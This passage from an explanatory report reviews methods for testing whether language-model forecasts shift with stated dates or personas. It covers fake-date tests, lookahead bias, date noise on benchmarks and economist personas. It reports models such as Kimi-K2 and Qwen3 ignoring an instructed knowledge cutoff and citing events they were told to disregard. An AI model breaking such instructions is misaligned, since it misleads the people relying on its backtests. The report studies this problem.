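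Splitting the answers into two halves avoids this. For WTD, the tester picks the worst questions with one half and measures their losses with the other, which gives 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 instead of 10.0. To measure the overall size of the shifts, the tester computes each question's shift in each half and multiplies the two. The errors in the halves are independent, so the product's expected value is exactly $\Delta_i^2$.

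INS can be adapted to forecasts by replacing $c_{ij}$ with $p_{ij}$, the average probability that the model gives the event. But Zhang and colleagues average over contexts before taking the absolute value, so if five personas raised a forecast by 10 points and five lowered it by 10, $\Delta_i$ would be zero. Averaging first may be acceptable for ten batches of random text, but personas and dates could plausibly shift forecasts in different directions, so the absolute value should be taken for each context separately. This raises the floor, the average value that random variation alone would produce. With 20 baseline answers, two answers in each of ten contexts and a standard deviation of 6 points, the floor rises from 1.5 points to 3.6.

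WTD needs a bigger change, because a lower probability is not necessarily a worse one. If the outcome $o_i$ is known (1 or 0), the damage to a forecast can be the rise in its squared error,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(p_{ij}-o_i)^2 - (p_{i0}-o_i)^2,$$

averaged over the tenth of questions where it is greatest. This is partly a matter of luck. If a context moves a correct forecast of 30% to 40%, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.36 when the event happens and rises from 0.09 to 0.16 when it doesn't, so the worst tail will be full of unlucky outcomes. Before any outcomes are known, a tester can report the largest tenth of absolute shifts, as in the table, which measures the exposure to harm without showing how much harm occurred.

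### Comparing whole distributions

Suppose a model always answers 50% to the baseline prompt, but with a date added it answers 20% half the time and 80% the other half. The average is still 50%, so every measure above is zero, yet someone who asks once will get a forecast 30 percentage points away from the baseline. A *permutation test* can detect this change in the distribution of answers.

The reasoning is that if the context has no effect, the labels "baseline" and "context" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no difference. Eliseev and Seleznev applied the test to their 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the false one. They measured the gap between the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each possible value, this takes the share of forecasts at or below it in each set, and it reports the largest difference between the shares. They then pooled the 200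 forecasts, divided them at random into two new sets of 100, and recalculated the statistic, 10,000 times in all. In the version that Rauba and colleagues give, the *p-value* is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when this falls below 0.05.

With too few answers, the test cannot detect even a large effect. Suppose the baseline answers are 30, 31 and 32%, and the answers with the context are 38, 39 and 40%. There are 20 ways to divide six numbers into two labelled sets of three, and two of them completely separate the low numbers from the high ones. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

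Running many tests creates the opposite danger, a false positive. At a threshold of 0.05, a model that ignored the date would have a 98% chance of failing on at least one of 80 dates, if the tests were independent. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 80 dates the threshold becomes 0.000625, and even perfect separation needs at least seven answers to each prompt to reach it.

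Rauba and colleagues also use the test to check sensitivity and responsiveness together. They asked models for recommendations about patients at risk of heart disease, then changed the prompts. Some changes, such as a new name for the patient, should not have affected the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in another risk group, should have. For each model, they counted how often the test detected a change in the advice after each kind of edit. Phi-3 did best when they accepted up to 1% false alarms, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. They compared written advice by similarity of meaning, so this is not evidence about forecasts, but the same comparison works for numbers.

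### Why "not significant" does not mean stable

A tester who asks three questions and finds no significant shift has learned very little. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, because a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. To show invariance, a tester has to reject the hypothesis that the shift is large.

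The usual method is an *equivalence test*, which consists of two one-sided tests. The tester first sets a margin, say 2 points, then tests the hypothesis that the true average shift is +2 points or more and the hypothesis that it is −2 or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Suppose the average signed shift is 0.5 points. With 100 questions and a standard error of 0.6, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the test establishes equivalence. With ten questions and a standard error of 1.8, it runs from −2.5 to 3.5, which is neither a significant difference nor evidence of stability.

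In a large sample, by contrast, an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials, therefore reports the smallest equivalence margin the data support. In the example with 100 questions, that would be 1.5 points. Reporting this figure also stops a researcher from picking a generous margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models performed detectably differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent because the margin was 10 points. That margin may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but it would be useless for the firm that buys insurance at a forecast of 35% and not at 25%.

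An equivalence test on the average signed shift misses shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. A stricter test would estimate the average squared shift from split halves and put an upper limit on it. If the limit is 9 squared points, the root-mean-square shift is at most 3 points.

Eliseev and Seleznev test whether forecasts are exactly equal. They acknowledge that letting forecasts vary within some range would be more realistic, but chose exact equality because that range is hard to set. Forecasts can therefore fail their test even if the date barely changes them, so one has to look at the size of the difference to judge how much the date matters.

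### Putting a price on inconsistency

A rise from 50% to 54% and a rise from 1% to 5% are both four percentage points, but the second makes the event five times as likely. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the trader could buy and sell without limit at fixed prices, any inconsistency would yield unlimited profit, so the paper assumes a market maker who adjusts the price as the trader buys or sells. A trader who moves the price from $a$ to $b$ gains $\log(b/a)$ dollars if the event happens and $\log\big((1-b)/(1-a)\big)$ if it doesn't, using natural logarithms.

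Suppose a model gives the same event probabilities $p$ and $q$ under two contexts. The trader moves both prices to a common value $r$ and gains

$$2\log r - \log(pq) \quad\text{if the event happens,}$$
$$2\log(1-r) - \log\big((1-p)(1-q)\big) \quad\text{if it does not.}$$

Raising $r$ increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. Solving for $r$ gives

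$$r = \frac{\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}},$$

and putting this back into either line gives the *arbitrage metric*:

$$V = -2\log\Big(\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\Big).$$

For forecasts of 70% and 40%, the trader moves both prices to 55.5% and makes 9.5 cents whatever happens. A change from 1% to 5% scores about 0.016, more than the roughly 0.010 for a change from 50% to 60%, though it is less than half as large in points. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation because they want to tolerate small differences between runs, such as 48% and 50% for the same election candidate, which score 0.0004.

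However, the metric does not remove sampling noise. If single answers near 50% have a standard deviation of 6 points, noise alone would push the score over 0.01 in about 24% of comparisons. This would almost never happen with ten answers to each prompt. The metric is also infinite if a model answers 0% once and 100% another time, so a tester using single answers from a model like DeepSeek has to set limits on the probabilities first.

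Paleka and colleagues offer a second metric, which for two forecasts of one event is

$$\frac{|p-q|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)+0.001}},$$

with a violation above 0.129. They derive it by imagining a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often the event occurs. That number sets how strict the check is and has nothing to do with how much a given model's answers vary, so this metric is no substitute for repeated sampling either.

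### Questions whose true probability is known

All these methods compare a model's forecasts with each other, so a model can pass while being wrong in the same way every time. Eliseev and Seleznev note, for example, that a model might use forbidden knowledge of later events under both the real date and the false one, and so give matching forecasts. On questions with a known probability, a tester can also check accuracy.

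For *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote many thousands of such questions. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to name the colour of the marble they grab. Others concern lightning striking one of two species of tree, or a number drawn uniformly from an interval. The researchers calculated the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities, adding together variants such as "red" and "Red". In the marble question, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is 50.2%.

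On the marble and word problems, a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the truth than any of the 12 models. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. When a prompt mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, it tended to favour whichever colour had more marbles.

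These models date from 2024 or earlier. Lovering and colleagues measured how the models continue a sentence, so the result doesn't show that the models' written probabilities are as poor.

The same questions can test invariance. A tester can add a date or a recipe to the marble problem, and the correct answer is still 50.2%, so any shift away from it is an error of known size. For comparison, the tester can make a matched relevant change by raising the number of red marbles to 150, which should move the answer to about 60%. But the marble problem doesn't require a model to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, so a model could handle it perfectly and still let a date affect its forecast of an election.

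## Does the date stated in the prompt change forecasts?

The date stated in the prompt can change forecasts a great deal. The model Kimi-K2 forecast an interest rate of 0% a year later when given US economic figures for November 2008 with their real date, but 2.5% when the same figures were dated 2030. Experiments like this measure forecasts directly, while the other large body of evidence on dates concerns benchmark answers.

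A date can change a forecast for three reasons. It may be *evidence*, as when a later date makes it less likely that a chief executive is still in charge. It may trigger *recall*, because training data that cover 2009 include the outcome of a forecast made in November 2008. Recall makes a model look more accurate on past events than it will be on future ones. The date may also act as *noise*, because any change to the input slightly alters the token probabilities. Changing the date from 3 June to 4 June may therefore change the forecast even if the extra day has no bearing on the event.

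### The two fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, designed their tests to check *backtests*, in which a researcher scores a model on forecasts of past events. As in the example from 2005, a model receives the same US economic figures twice, once with their real date and once with February 15, 2030. There are 80 real dates, one in the middle of each quarter from May 2005 to February 2025. The growth and inflation figures are those first published, because later revisions would contain information that no forecaster had at the time.

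The two tests differ only in the cutoff date, after which the model must ignore what it knows about the world. In *fake date test I*, the cutoff is three years before the real date, so the prompt for November 2008 forbids knowledge from after November 2005. The forecasts under the two dates should then match, if two assumptions hold:

1. The model uses only the figures in the prompt and information from before the cutoff.
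2. With the same figures and cutoff, changing the date does not change the distribution of forecasts, provided both dates are at least three years after the cutoff.

If the forecasts differ, at least one assumption is false. Eliseev and Seleznev mainly blame the first, because a separate check suggested that the second was roughly true.

In *fake date test II*, the cutoff is the real date, as in an ordinary backtest. The model is now allowed to use everything up to November 2008, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers two months earlier. That knowledge could lower its forecast without the model breaking the instruction. Eliseev and Seleznev call this *context bias*. Context bias still makes a backtest misleading, because the model will lack such background for dates after its training data ends. A model that passed test I and failed test II would probably have only context bias. All three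 models failed both tests, so test II cannot separate the two problems.

The failures were clear. In test I, the p-value was at most 0.00008 for every model and variable, after correction for the 80 dates. In test II, with the same correction, Kimi-K2's interest rate forecasts differed detectably on at least 59 of the 80 dates and its inflation forecasts on at least 40. On eight dates, in 2009 and from May 2020 to February 2021, neither Kimi-K2's nor Qwen3's interest rate forecasts differed detectably. The rate was already zero then and the economy was smaller than a year before, which probably left little room for the forecasts to differ.

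### November 2008 and May 2021

The gaps were especially wide around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. For two dates, Eliseev and Seleznev read 20 randomly chosen answers for each combination of model, variable and version. The table shows one published answer of each kind from test I.

| Figures in the prompt | Forecast for a year later | Model | Real date | Dated 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
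| November 2008: interest rate 1.0%, growth 0.8%, inflation 3.7% | Interest rate | Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| | | Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| May 2021: interest rate 0.0%, growth 0.4%, inflation 4.2% | Growth | Kimi-K2 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| | | Qwen3 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.2% | −0.8% |

The interest rate in November 2009 was zero. Kimi-K2's explanation for its correct forecast openly violated the 2005 cutoff by citing damaged credit markets and a 40% fall in share prices since 2007. DeepSeek's explanation mentioned no such events. Its reasoning was that weak growth was a more urgent problem than high inflation, so the central bank would cut rates. Under the 2030 date, its reasoning from the same figures was that inflation was more urgent, so the central bank would raise rates. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, and only comparing them gives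 grounds for suspicion.

In the 2021 case, all three models treated the economy as recovering from the pandemic when the prompt stated the real date, although the cutoff was May 2018. Most of Qwen3's answers mentioned the pandemic period only to say that the instruction ruled out information from it, but these answers still forecast higher growth than Qwen3's answers to prompts dated 2030.

Nearly all the forbidden knowledge in these answers came from between the cutoff and the forecast date, and an ordinary backtest would allow models to use it. Test I therefore shows that the models did not obey the cutoff, but not that they used the outcomes they were supposed to forecast. A model might have confused the two dates in the prompt and treated the forecast date as the cutoff. Test II removes that confusion, and Eliseev and Seleznev still found some clear cases of models using information from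 after the forecast date. Asked to forecast inflation a year ahead from August 2008, Qwen3 justified a low forecast by the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". Such cases were rare in the answers they read, but knowledge of the outcome could also affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

### Lookahead bias

*Lookahead bias* is the use of knowledge from after the date at which a past forecast is supposed to be made. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, define it by comparing two models. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model trained on all the data, and $\theta_t$ those of the same model if its training data had stopped at date $t$. For a question $Q$ asked as of date $t$, with $\delta(Q)$ as the answer, there is lookahead bias when

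$$\delta_{\theta}(Q) \neq \delta_{\theta_t}(Q).$$

For example, a model trained on data up to 2007 might rate a 2007 article about house prices as optimistic, while a model also trained on data about the crisis that followed might rate it as negative. The second model's knowledge of the crisis is in its parameters rather than the article, so checking the prompt for later information will not reveal the problem. Testers usually can't run this comparison either, because training a separate large model for each past date would cost too much.

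Lopez-Lira and colleagues found direct signs of memorised outcomes. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time, though this figure is imprecise because it covers at most eight quarters. They also argue that a lower score under the instruction would not have proved that the model had forgotten anything, since it might have given worse answers only because the instruction cast it as a forecaster in 2010.

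A date and little else can bring out this knowledge. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, used a query containing little more than a firm and a date to estimate the probability that a model had absorbed the outcome. The estimate was clearly positive for dates covered by the training data and fell almost to zero right after the data ended. They then examined LLM forecasts of share returns, based on news headlines, and of firms' investment, based on transcripts of calls with investors. Both sets of forecasts were more accurate where recall was more likely, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant after the training data ended. These results link recall to the accuracy of actual forecasts, which a test of memory alone can't do.

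Deleting the date may not prevent recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o part of a transcript in which placeholders had replaced every name, number, place and date. The model still correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. Similarly, a model might recognise figures from November 2008 even when the prompt gives the date as 2030, and the fake date tests would then understate the bias. Eliseev and Seleznev saw few signs of such recognition in the answers they read.

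### Other ways the future leaks into a backtest

Memorised outcomes are one form of *temporal leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several others, including one in which the model can deduce the answer from the date of the test. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, chosen because the answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows the year can therefore deduce that the answer is no, and a hidden system prompt could tell it the year. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this or a similar way.

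Search engines also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the events of January 6, 2021. Some pages also have the wrong date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024.

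Stating a different knowledge cutoff in the prompt can also change what a model says about events near the end of its training data. GPT-4o normally reports that its knowledge ends in October 2023, and it denied knowing of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly replied that they had met on November 15. The model may have guessed the day rather than recalled it, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

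### Dates the model cannot remember

A model can't recall outcomes for dates after its training data end, so tests with those dates can only show effects of the date as evidence or as noise. Eliseev and Seleznev used such dates to check their second assumption. They took five sets of economic figures, from November 2008 to February 2025, set the cutoff at August 2025, and gave the prompts quarterly dates up to November 2035. They compared the forecasts under each date with those from prompts dated February 15, 2030.

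Small p-values were somewhat more common than chance would explain, so the date had some effect. To find the worst cases, Eliseev and Seleznev left out dates before August 2028 and looked for combinations of model, variable and figures in which at least a tenth of the comparisons had a p-value of 0.001 or less. Ten of the 45 combinations met this threshold, seven from Qwen3, three from DeepSeek and none from Kimi-K2. In most of these ten, the largest gap between the forecasts for any two future dates was still much smaller than the gap between those for the real date and 2030.

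Some of the Qwen3 cases were caused by the month in the prompt, which affected its growth forecasts when it was given the figures of August 2013 or August 2021. There is no obvious reason for this, since growth over a full year should have no regular seasonal pattern. The original tests compared real dates in May, August and November with a false date in February, so the change of month could have affected the results. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore repeated the Qwen3 growth test using the same month as the real date, but in 2030, and large differences remained.

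The February 2025 figures were an exception. Swapping one future date for another changed some of Qwen3's growth and inflation forecasts about as much as replacing the real date with 2030 did, so a failure there does not necessarily mean the model used knowledge it was not supposed to use. For 2008 and 2021, date sensitivity alone is far too small to explain the results. The check covers only three models and one prompt format, and Eliseev and Seleznev advise others to repeat it in their own experiments.

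### A hidden date that changes every day

The largest experiment on the date as noise used benchmark questions, not forecasts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open-weight models the same questions under every date in 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. A model that they used as a checker classified none of the questions as dependent on the date. For each model and test, they report the gap between the best and worst dates:

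| Test | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice, general knowledge | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate-level science | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice, school science | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, worked step by step | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
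| WMT | Translation from English, scored by the BLEU measure | 1.5 to 1.9, depending on the language | 2.8 |

On the multiple-choice tests, calibration error also varied with the stated date. The gap between the best and worst dates averaged 2.7 points and reached 6.2 at most. Showing the models five solved examples first reduced the average gap in accuracy only slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

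Each of these gaps is the difference between the highest and lowest of about 365 daily scores. If the scores are normally distributed and independent from day to day, the expected gap is nearly six standard deviations over a year, compared with 2.7 over a week. Testing more days would therefore tend to produce a larger gap even if the date had no greater effect on forecasts.

Small tests make the scatter larger. MMLU has 14,042 questions, but nearly all the reported gaps are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the experiment used about 285 of them. The GSM8K gaps likewise suggest that it used about 132 of 1,319 questions. The largest gap on GPQA, which has 198 questions, is 12 questions.

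For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.78% across the year. Average accuracy was about 67%, so the standard deviation was 0.5 points, a quarter of the 2.1-point gap between the model's best and worst dates. Accuracy on two randomly chosen dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points, or fewer than two questions out of 285.

No date reliably raised or lowered accuracy, and accuracy showed no common trend over the year. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models on the same test, a date moved both to the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A larger test would therefore shrink the effect on the total score, because gains on some questions would cancel losses on others. If the changes are independent across questions, the standard deviation of Llama's score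 on the full MMLU would be about 0.07 points. But individual answers would be no more stable, so the cancellation doesn't help someone who asks for a single forecast.

The unstable answers were mostly those in which the model had little confidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. When two options are close, a small shift in probability can change which one the model picks. But high confidence does not guarantee a stable answer, since Gemma 3 4B gave an average of 89% even to the answers that changed.

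### Does step-by-step reasoning amplify the date?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that changing the date in the prompt changes a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU questions varied more from date to date when it reasoned in writing before answering than when they read its answer directly from the token probabilities. They explain that the date changes an early word, which changes the words after it and eventually the answer. That is plausible, but the written reasoning was also sampled randomly, which adds variation that reading the token probabilities does not.

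The researchers fixed the *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, so repeating a prompt under one date gave identical text. Sampling noise still affected comparisons between dates, because once a new date changes one word of the answer, the rest is in effect a fresh sample. If a model had a 95% chance of solving each of 132 problems on every date, its best and worst scores over a year would still differ by about 11 points, more than the average gap on GSM8K. Running several seeds under each date would show how much of the variation the date caused.

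The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and a smaller test of GPT-5.1 largely avoids it too. With reasoning switched off and the sampling temperature set to zero, the model's accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points over the week of December 3–9, 2025. Running each test twice under each date gave identical scores. However, OpenAI's servers supply the date, so both runs had to take place on that day, and any other overnight change to the service would have looked like an effect of the date.

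Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than *batch size* (how many requests a computer processes together) or numerical precision, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficient of variation in accuracy was 0.78% for the date, 0.61% for eight batch sizes and 0.52% for three levels of precision. An estimate of variation based on three values is extremely uncertain, and the coefficients for calibration error were nearly equal for the date and precision, at 2.56% and 2.54%. Accuracy varied as much across six rewordings of the system prompt as it did across dates, which suggests that dates had no special effect in this experiment.

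### What a model does with a year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year a model treats as the present, both by asking it for the year and by checking which verb it would use after a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If "was" is more likely than "is" or "will", the model is treating that year as past. The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer favoured. In 13 models that had only the initial stage of training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

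The year stated in a system prompt had much less effect on the year implied by a model's verbs than on the year the model reported. The researchers trained a small model to expect the year in its system prompt and then tested it on 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model reported the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Newer models showed the same gap. Qwen3.5-9B reported every year correctly, but its verbs matched only 1.1% of them. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest verb match rate, at 53%.

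A model given a prompt dated 2030 may only partly treat 2030 as the present. It could correctly place the next election after that date while still writing as if the present were the end of its training data. van Adrichem and colleagues also found that, in one model, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token controlled the tense. When they replaced its value with the value from a different year, the predicted verb changed to match. The process resembled how models recall facts. The finding suggests one way that "2008" and "2030" could lead a model to treat the same figures differently, but the experiments concerned verbs, and nobody has traced a forecast this way.

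Models can also mistake an irrelevant date for evidence. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page and asked, for example, which team an ice hockey player belonged to on a given day. Each version came with the date an editor had saved it, which mattered, and the date someone had later downloaded it, which did not. For a question about July 16, the two download dates might be July 16 and 17. Five open-weight models scored 38 to 51 points lower in accuracy when the older version had the July 16 download date than when the newer version had it. Telling the models not to choose by download date made little difference.

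Two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most 2.3 points in the same test, so not all models have this weakness. Reasoning reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30 points to 11. This need not conflict with the Llama result. Reasoning may help a model notice that a misleading date is irrelevant to the question, but it also produces more text in which random variation can build up. The test used questions about recorded facts, but its results matter for forecasting systems that read news articles with several dates.

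### Telling evidence, recall and noise apart

The three effects leave different patterns, which a tester can look for separately:

| Role of the date | Expected pattern | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Forecasts move in the direction that the passing of time implies | Ask whether a chief executive will still be in charge, with a stated yearly rate of departure, and compare the change with the correct one |
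| Recall | Forecasts move towards the actual outcome, and only for dates that the training data cover | Compare accuracy before and after the training data end |
| Noise | Forecasts move in no consistent direction, and different models disagree | Change the date by one day in a question with a known probability, such as the colour of a marble |

By this standard, the 2008 and 2021 results are not noise, because in each case the real date moved all three models' forecasts in the same direction and their explanations often referred to actual conditions at the time. The 2024 benchmark results do look like noise, because the models agreed on good and bad dates no more often than chance. A failed fake date test is therefore a reason to distrust a model's record on past events, but it does not imply that forecasts of next year will shift by two or three points with the date.

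A model cannot recall the outcome of a question about next year, so changing the date in the prompt can act only as evidence or as noise. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this most directly, using dates up to 2035, and found that most shifts were small. Their check covered interest rates, growth and inflation. Neither it nor the 2024 experiment measured how far a hidden date moves the stated probability of a future event.

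## Does giving the model a persona or an audience change forecasts?

Telling a model that it is an economist barely changes its economic forecasts, but telling it which decades shaped that economist's thinking can change them by more than a percentage point. Both findings come from numerical estimates of inflation and similar figures, not probabilities of events. Researchers have tested probabilities more directly with another kind of context, the opinions users state in their questions.

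### Thousands of economists, nearly one forecast

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks experts to forecast inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), growth and unemployment in the euro area. GPT-4o answered 50 quarterly rounds, from early 2013 to mid-2025, with each of 2,368 personas, such as a financial economist who studies how closely the euro area's economic cycle follows that of the United States. For comparison, it also answered each round 100 times without a persona.

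For every round, variable and horizon, Iadisernia and Camassa took the median forecast and measured its error. The average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.31. A weak test could have given the same result, but this one was fairly precise. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.01 points, so a true difference of even 0.05 points is unlikely. (That calculation treats the forecasts as independent, which those made in the same quarter are not.)

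Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the forecasts stayed the same, so the spread among the personas is better evidence. These are standard deviations in percentage points, for a typical round:

| Forecast | Among personas | Among human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Growth, next year | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.02 | 0.58 |

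For most variables and horizons, the middle half of the personas' forecasts were typically identical. Some of the small remaining spread is sampling noise, so the effect of the personas is even smaller than that spread.

However, two features of the design made large shifts unlikely. Iadisernia and Camassa removed any persona that expressed a judgement, such as a technologist who thought central banks were holding back growth. They also put the latest economic data, the central bank's most recent statement and the previous round's median forecasts into every prompt. When the prompt already includes an expert forecast of 1.8% inflation, a persona's interest in economic cycles adds almost nothing.

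### Two economists who remember different decades

In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) used personas with very different experiences of inflation. He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o a file of economic data and asked them to forecast US inflation for each month of 2021, when it averaged 6.93% and surprised nearly all forecasters. The "experienced" persona had worked as an economist since the early 1970s and remembered the 1973 oil embargo and the years of high inflation that followed. The "young" persona had started in the mid-2000s and had known only low inflation. The neutral prompt was only "You are an economist".

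Stevanović repeated the experiment with the data available in January, April, July and October 2021. Here are the average forecasts for the whole year at three of those dates, with both models combined:

| Data from | Experienced | Young | Gap in points | Months left to forecast | Gap over those months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 12 | 1.45 |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 9 | 2.27 |
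| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 3 | 1.53 |

Stevanović interprets the fall to 0.38 as the young persona learning from high inflation figures and catching up. The last column, which is not in his paper, suggests otherwise. By October, the data file already contained nine of the twelve months, which were the same for both personas. For the remaining three months, the experienced persona forecast 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%, so they disagreed about the future slightly more than they had in January.

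A simple model of learning from experience, similar to the one Stevanović uses, shows how a biography could have this effect. Suppose a forecaster believes that inflation tends to return to a long-run average $m$, and that a share $b$ of any gap from that average persists into the next period. If inflation is now $\pi$, the forecast for the next period is

$$m + b(\pi - m).$$

Two people both see that inflation is 5%. One who has learned from recent decades that $m$ is 2% and $b$ is 0.5 will forecast 3.5%. The other, whose memories include the 1970s, might put $m$ at 4% and $b$ at 0.8, and forecast 4.8%.

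The models' explanations fit this account. Writing as the experienced economist, they treated 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation and compared 2021 to 1972–1974. As the young economist, they dismissed the same growth as noise and compared 2021 to 2010–2012. Stevanović warns that such explanations are generated text and may not reflect how the models arrived at their numbers.

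### Why the two results are compatible

Unlike an interest in economic cycles, a memory of the 1970s gives a reason to expect higher or lower inflation, at least in a year like 2021, when recent decades and earlier ones suggested different outcomes. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the contrast, because both experiments used a version of GPT-4o.

The prompts also differed in ways other than biography. Stevanović did not supply a consensus forecast, which left the persona more room to influence the model's answer. He also told the young economist that its view of inflation was "anchored" to the previous twenty years of calm, which nearly dictates a low forecast. That statement, rather than the career dates, may have pushed the young persona's forecasts below the neutral ones at every date. Testing a prompt with only the career dates would show how much the biography contributes,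 and adding the consensus forecast would show whether the effect persists when the model has a number to follow.

### What if the models remembered 2021?

Both models' training data included what happened in 2021, so their forecasts may contain leaked knowledge. Stevanović assumes that the leak moves every persona's forecast by the same amount. Let $\mu_E$ and $\mu_Y$ be the forecasts that the experienced and young personas would give without any leak, and $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_Y$ the amounts that the leak adds. The observed gap is then

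$$(\mu_E - \mu_Y) + (\lambda_E - \lambda_Y),$$

and the second bracket is zero if the assumption holds. But if the leak added 1.0 points to the experienced persona's January forecast and 0.4 to the young one's, it would account for 0.6 of the 1.45 points.

That is a real possibility. Articles written after 2021 often compare that year's inflation to the 1970s, so a prompt about the oil embargo might bring back more of what happened than a prompt about the 2008 financial crisis would. Stevanović discusses this risk and offers three replies, none of which settles the matter:

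- He points out that the young persona's prompt also uses terms from later commentary on 2021, such as the "Great Moderation", the long period of stable inflation before 2008. This doesn't show that both prompts trigger equal recall.
- He argues that recall could hardly produce a gap that narrows as new data arrive. But for the months still to be forecast, the gap was no narrower in October than in January.
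- He notes that the neutral persona's forecasts always fell between the other two. They would also do so if the 1970s biography encouraged recall and the "anchored" view suppressed it.

The instruction that the economist knows nothing after the forecast date is weak protection against leakage, because models often broke similar instructions in the fake date tests. Repeating the experiment for a year after the training data end would be a more convincing check, since the data could not contain the outcome. The assumption of no leakage matters only for explaining the gap. The persona changed the forecast whether it made the model weigh history differently or recall information from 2021.

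Each model answered each prompt only five times, but there is some evidence that the differences between personas were not due to chance. If single answers had a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two averages of five would have a standard error of 0.63 points. Claude's gap in January was 1.56 points, about two and a half times that. The three personas also kept the same order at all four dates, which would happen about once in 216 tries if the orders were random and the dates independent. A more serious limitation is that Stevanović used only one text for each persona and studied only one year, which was unusual. More runs could not show whether a different biography would have the same effect, or whether memories of the 1970s would have mattered in 2015.

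### Do personas improve accuracy?

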